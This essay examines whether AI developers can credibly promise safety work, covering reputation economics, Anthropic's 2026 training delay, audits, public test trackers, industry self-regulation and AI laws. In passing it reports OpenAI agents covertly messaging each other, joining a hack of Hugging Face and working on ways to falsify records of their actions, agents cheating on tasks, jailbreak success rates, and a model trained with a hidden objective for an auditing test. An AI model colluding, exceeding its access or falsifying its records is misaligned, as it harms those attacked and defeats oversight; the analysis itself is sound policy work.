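Even with such an AI, a developer would still have to buy chips and electricity. Anthropic couldn't meet its spending commitments for long without customers, and governments could still restrict what it sells. A developer is therefore likely to need customers and partners for longer than it needs human researchers. Unfortunately, the researchers are the ones who can see whether the developer is neglecting safety.

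### A good record with older models

Even a developer that still needs everyone's trust may no longer be able to earn it through its record. One researcher told Mills that once models are smart enough to trick people, many existing safety methods "sort of go out the window." Years of careful work on earlier models would then be little evidence of whether the developer could control the next one.

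Suppose customers are 95% sure that a developer can keep a familiar kind of model safe, but only 50% sure for a new kind. If they can't tell which kind the next model will be, and think both equally likely, their confidence that the developer can keep it safe falls to 72.5%. A hospital that requires 80% would leave, even though the developer has done nothing wrong. The developer can therefore lose part of its premium just as its temptation to neglect safety grows.

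Fresh doubt can also be useful, because a developer that customers are almost sure of can slack off with little damage to its reputation. A new kind of model forces the developer to prove itself again, much as a change of leadership might. But this works only if customers can see how the new model behaves.

Reputation and repeated dealings increasingly can't keep AI developers investing in safety that no contract can specify. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

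Some insiders would like the strongest models to stay inside the companies. Customers could then still buy products for business, science and mathematics, but they would be judging those products and not the model behind them. A 5% chance of discovery is already too low to deter a saving of 20, so it would certainly not deter a developer from taking a prize of 100.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

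Anthropic slowed some of its work while these jumps were under way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to make its behaviour match human intentions more closely. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

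Anthropic paused general releases, planning to resume them once it had improved its filters against misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had limited its own use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

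Anthropic has delayed one training run but has not stopped its other research. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project thinks it will make very little difference. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the median estimate from the group's model is a delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

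The 14-day wait could matter more. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

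Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. If Anthropic's closest rival is 90 days behind, launching its next model six weeks late would cut Anthropic's lead by almost half, or by about 3% if its researchers make up all but three days of the delay. How much outsiders can learn about Anthropic from the delay depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

### Restraint or a cheap signal?

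The case that Anthropic's restraint was real starts with the pressure it faced to keep going. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic slowed down alone less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. While they do this work, these people can't help build the next model.

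Anthropic would also find it hard to fake a pause in front of its own staff. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that someone would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover to keep racing.

Another reader asked whether the pause meant anything, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Investors also didn't behave as if Anthropic had given up much. Nolan reports that its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated that weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the pause.

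Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day wait. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the details, Häggström revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

The announcement is good evidence of care only if a careless developer would not have made it. Suppose a reputation for care adds 5 to any developer's profits. A pause that costs 2 is then profitable for both careful and careless developers, so customers learn nothing from it. A careless developer would not pause for the same reputation if pausing cost 20. By this standard, the paused releases and the staff transfers are better evidence than the pretraining delay, because they more clearly required Anthropic to give up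 income and research.

Amodei argues that responsible conduct also brings commercial benefits. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some recruits may name a practice just to fit in. If Amodei is right, though, Anthropic may be gaining from its restraint, which would make that restraint weaker evidence of the company's character but give Anthropic a reason to continue.

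A developer's reason to protect its reputation could disappear near the end of the race. A third LessWrong reader did not expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain, but thought this could change once superintelligence was only months away. Customers who agree can trust Anthropic this year without assuming that they could still trust it at that point.

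January will be a harder test if a rival launches a much stronger model while Anthropic's safeguards are still unfinished. Amodei has said the company could extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. But Anthropic will judge its own progress, and if it quietly starts training too early, its staff will know well before its customers do.

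## Which outside checks make such promises stronger, and which weaken them?

Audits, public tests and laws can give outsiders some of what a developer's staff know. Such checks should make a developer more careful, but they can weaken its reasons to do safety work that nobody checks.

### How a written contract can destroy an unwritten one

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, studied a firm that pays two bonuses. A written contract requires the first, which depends on an imperfect measure such as the number of sales. The firm merely promises the second, b, for good work that it and the worker can see but no court could verify. It will pay b only if

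(V − F) / r ≥ b

where V is its yearly profit while workers trust it, F is its yearly profit after it breaks its word, and r is the interest rate.

Workers who stop believing the firm's promises may still accept a written contract. If that contract would lose money on its own, a firm that breaks its word has to close and earns nothing afterward, so F is zero. Using a better performance measure in the written contract then raises only V, the value of keeping its word, so the firm can credibly promise a larger unwritten bonus. If the written contract is profitable on its own, a better measure raises F by more than V, and the unwritten bonus has to shrink.

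Having a poor written contract to fall back on can greatly reduce a firm's profit. In an example from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's 1993 working paper, with particular costs and an 8% interest rate, a firm that relied only on an unwritten bonus would earn about 88% of the highest possible profit. A written contract based on a poor measure might earn only 37%. But if the firm could fall back on that contract, workers wouldn't believe any promise of an unwritten bonus, and the firm would earn only 37%.

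Both effects can occur in the base case. Suppose outsiders have a 15% chance of discovering a year of neglect. Neglect then costs the developer 13.5 on average but saves it 20, so the developer cheats. If a contract enforced 8 of the 20 that the developer should spend on safety, neglecting the rest would save only 12, and the developer would keep its promise.

Now suppose outsiders discover neglect 25% of the time. Neglect then costs the developer 22.5 on average, which is enough to make it do all the safety work without a contract. But the same contract might reassure customers so much that a developer caught neglecting the rest of the work would keep half its premium. Its average loss would then fall to 11.25, less than the 12 it could save by neglecting that work. It would do only the 8 that the contract requires, so customers would get less safety work than they did without a contract.

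### What companies do in practice

In a 2002 study, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed companies that bought information services from outside suppliers. Companies with more detailed contracts also tended to cooperate more closely with their suppliers, and companies with more of either tended to be more satisfied. Michael Ryall and Rachelle Sampson later read 52 contracts for joint technology projects and found that the contracts were more detailed and included more penalties when the companies did deals often. Zhi Cao and Fabrice Lumineau's 2015 review of 149 studies also found that contracts and trust usually go together.

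This evidence suggests that contracts rarely drive out trust, but it doesn't show that they create it. Good partners may write better contracts because they have learned what can go wrong. In experiments, where researchers decide which contracts are available, the result is often less encouraging. *Hybrid Contracting in Repeated Interactions* (Ganglmair, Klix and Shin, 2025) cites an experiment in which complete contracts tended to replace trust. In the Zurich experiment, enforcement raised effort but likewise left almost no lasting relationships.

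Ganglmair and colleagues show that the timing and flexibility of a contract matter too. In their model, two firms work together for a known number of periods. They cooperate early on because each fears losing the other's cooperation later. A contract that guarantees cooperation in the last periods, whatever happened before, removes this fear, so it can end the early cooperation. A more flexible contract can cover the last periods and still let a firm punish a partner that cheated earlier.

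A developer that expects to stop needing customers poses the same problem. A rule that took effect only once the developer's models reached some level of capability could support its earlier promises. But if the rule guaranteed the developer a licence at that point regardless of its record, the developer would have less reason to build a good record.

### Who chooses the auditor

An audit can strengthen a promise by making neglect easier to discover, if the auditor reports what it finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor who reported honestly risked losing the client.

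Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their 2013 paper covers 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were more accurate.

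Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest auditors cannot fully explain the improvement.

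The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the improvement at the worst polluters. They had a strong reason to cut it because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. Adding inspections alone doesn't work as well. In a later experiment by the same researchers, the regulator made many more visits to factories chosen at random, and average pollution hardly fell.

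The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeat measurements. Both would be harder to arrange in AI. An inspector can measure smoke again the next day, but no instrument can measure how carefully a developer looked for unknown dangers.

One substitute is to hide a known fault in a model and see who finds it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A regulator could use the same method to test auditors, or a developer's own testers, if the developer gave the regulator enough access.

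### What AI auditors can inspect

Auditors of AI developers now see much more than customers do, but mostly on terms the developers set. In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to find out what the agents had done.

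They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some had also worked on ways to falsify records of their actions. No customer could have learned this by using OpenAI's products.

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered, and the researchers did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent another attack. The visit was planned for two days. OpenAI twice invited the researchers back, after they asked how it had assembled the data and pointed out that the data was incomplete. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

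METR had no fee to lose, so it avoided one problem of the old Gujarat system, but it depended on OpenAI for access. An auditor that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism, even if it charges nothing. METR's report shows no obvious sign of this, but the danger would disappear if someone other than the developer decided which auditors get access.

In July, the governor of Illinois signed an AI bill that applies from 2027 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It requires independent outsiders to audit developers' safety practices every year, according to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). If developers choose and pay these auditors and nobody repeats the checks, the results in Gujarat suggest that customers should not rely heavily on the reports.

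### Public test results

Outsiders don't need permission to test a model that is already on sale. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes the results of 17 sets of safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, along with 78 reports on particular models. It writes the tests itself, publishes every result, and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a set of tests that measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example, an agent had to free up space on a shared system and deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A business can use this difference without knowing how either company tests its models.

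The tracker could therefore work like the grade cards that made Los Angeles restaurant kitchens cleaner. It opened only in December 2026, so nobody yet knows whether customers will respond. Developers may also concentrate on what a public score measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Private questions prevent memorisation, but a developer can still neglect anything outside the published categories.

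A low score can also make a model look safer than it is. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons, a single attempt to bypass them succeeds 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once within 50 attempts on the first model and within 12 on the second.

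Testers may also miss some bad behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute uses an AI system to search its test records for cheating, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that this system may miss some cases, so the true rates of cheating could be higher. A public tracker also can't cover models that developers keep for internal use.

### Two industries that inspected themselves

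Companies that share a reputation have a reason to check one another. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators knew that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them. That year they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant about every two years using experienced staff from other plants. INPO keeps the plants' ratings secret from the public but announces them at a meeting of its member companies' chief executives. The industry's insurer also uses the ratings when it sets premiums.

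The political scientist Joseph Rees described in 1994 how much INPO depended on the government. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then blamed the owner's senior management in a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

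Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, since the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The chemical industry tried something similar with weaker enforcement. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and four years later the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of good practice, but for many years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

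In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to join, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry can't easily regulate itself without penalties, because careless companies can join and benefit from the program's reputation.

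Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, they found that membership cut accidents by more than two thirds. An accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. This fits the share-price evidence that companies lost little reputation for harming strangers.

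The leading AI developers founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. It began with no power to inspect or punish its members, so it looked more like Responsible Care than INPO. AI developers would also find it harder to set up a body like INPO than the nuclear operators did. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by letting another company's engineers look around their plants. An AI developer that did the same would be showing its methods to a direct competitor. Inspectors who don't work for any developer could avoid this problem, but they would need to understand the latest models nearly as well as the people who build them.

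### Laws that enforce a developer's own words

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes some of a developer's published promises legally enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days. It also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and impose the most duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

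The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can meet that duty by following the Act's voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts in January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
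| Who receives the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

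The figures for New York's fines come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives $1 million as the limit for every violation. Either amount is tiny for these companies. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. For a company with a full year of sales at that rate, the European limit would be about $2 billion.

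A small fine can matter if it comes with a public finding that the developer broke its promise. Customers would then have proof of what they could only suspect before, and the developer could lose far more in business than in fines. New York is preparing to bring such cases. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November.

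Incident reports will affect developers' reputations less because the public won't see them. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy may make developers more candid, and INPO's ratings were also secret, but those reached chief executives and an insurer who could act on them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing the reports with other states through an existing system for financial regulators, which would at least let more officials see them.

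Many incidents also fall outside the definitions. Both laws count a loss of control over a model mainly when it kills or injures someone. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrow scope a mistake.

Developers also have a reason to promise less in a framework that is enforceable. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic publishes a separate framework to comply with the law and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

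Vague wording also makes it easier for developers to avoid keeping their promises, because a court can enforce a promise only if it can work out what the promise was. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement didn't apply to that model.

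Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules, and that the law will produce the evidence governments need. They also want California to become better able to check what developers report, because otherwise the state would mostly be trusting the developers.

Staff could do some of that checking. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to set up a way to report such dangers anonymously within the company. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Someone who trains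 models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts.

### Punishing only broken promises

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but doesn't say how demanding the framework must be. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a purer version of this idea. Two companies race for a large prize. Precautions cost money and slow a company down, but a company that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

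Suppose two companies are racing for a prize, and a reckless company moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. When the risk of disaster is below 33%, they do better on average if both are reckless, because they reach the prize sooner. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if both were careful, yet each tends towards recklessness. Above 78%, both choose to be careful anyway.

Han and colleagues argue that penalizing all reckless conduct does harm in the first range, where speed is worth the risk, and that a regulator rarely knows the risk in advance. They instead let companies promise each other to be careful, and punish only companies that break the promise, by slowing them down. A company that refuses to promise goes unpunished, but its rival will then usually be reckless too. This produced more careful conduct in the middle range than punishment alone did, without discouraging speed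 when the risk was low.

The model counts only the companies' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed millions of other people, a 33% chance of one would be far too high, and two companies that both declined to make a promise would endanger everyone else. In the model, the companies can also see whether a rival has kept its promise, which outsiders usually can't see with safety testing.

### Which company the law should bind

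A minimum standard would apply to developers that promise nothing. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. In the paper's model, a developer first makes a general-purpose AI system somewhat safe, a specialist such as an insurer then makes it safer for its own use, and the two share the revenue.

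Suppose each unit of safety brings in 1, which the developer and the insurer split equally, and a company that adds x units pays x²/100. Without regulation, each adds 25 units, for a total of 50, and makes a profit of 18.75. If the law requires the insurer's finished product to have at least 45 units, the developer can choose to add none, because the insurer will have to supply all 45. The developer's profit then rises to 22.5, the insurer's falls to 2.25, and the product has 5 fewer units of safety than it had without the law.

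In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 that applies only to the insurer has the same effect. A well-chosen pair of minimums has the opposite effect. If the developer must supply at least 50 units and the finished product must have at least 100, each company adds 50 and earns 25. Both are better off than without regulation, because each can invest without worrying that the other will leave it to do all the work.

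Laufer and colleagues find that a standard for the developer alone never backfires in this way. California and New York have therefore put their duties on the right companies, but they require a published framework rather than a minimum amount of safety. In the model, the regulator can also measure safety exactly. To enforce a minimum amount of careful testing, a state would first need auditors who could recognise careful testing and who didn't depend on the developer for fees or access.
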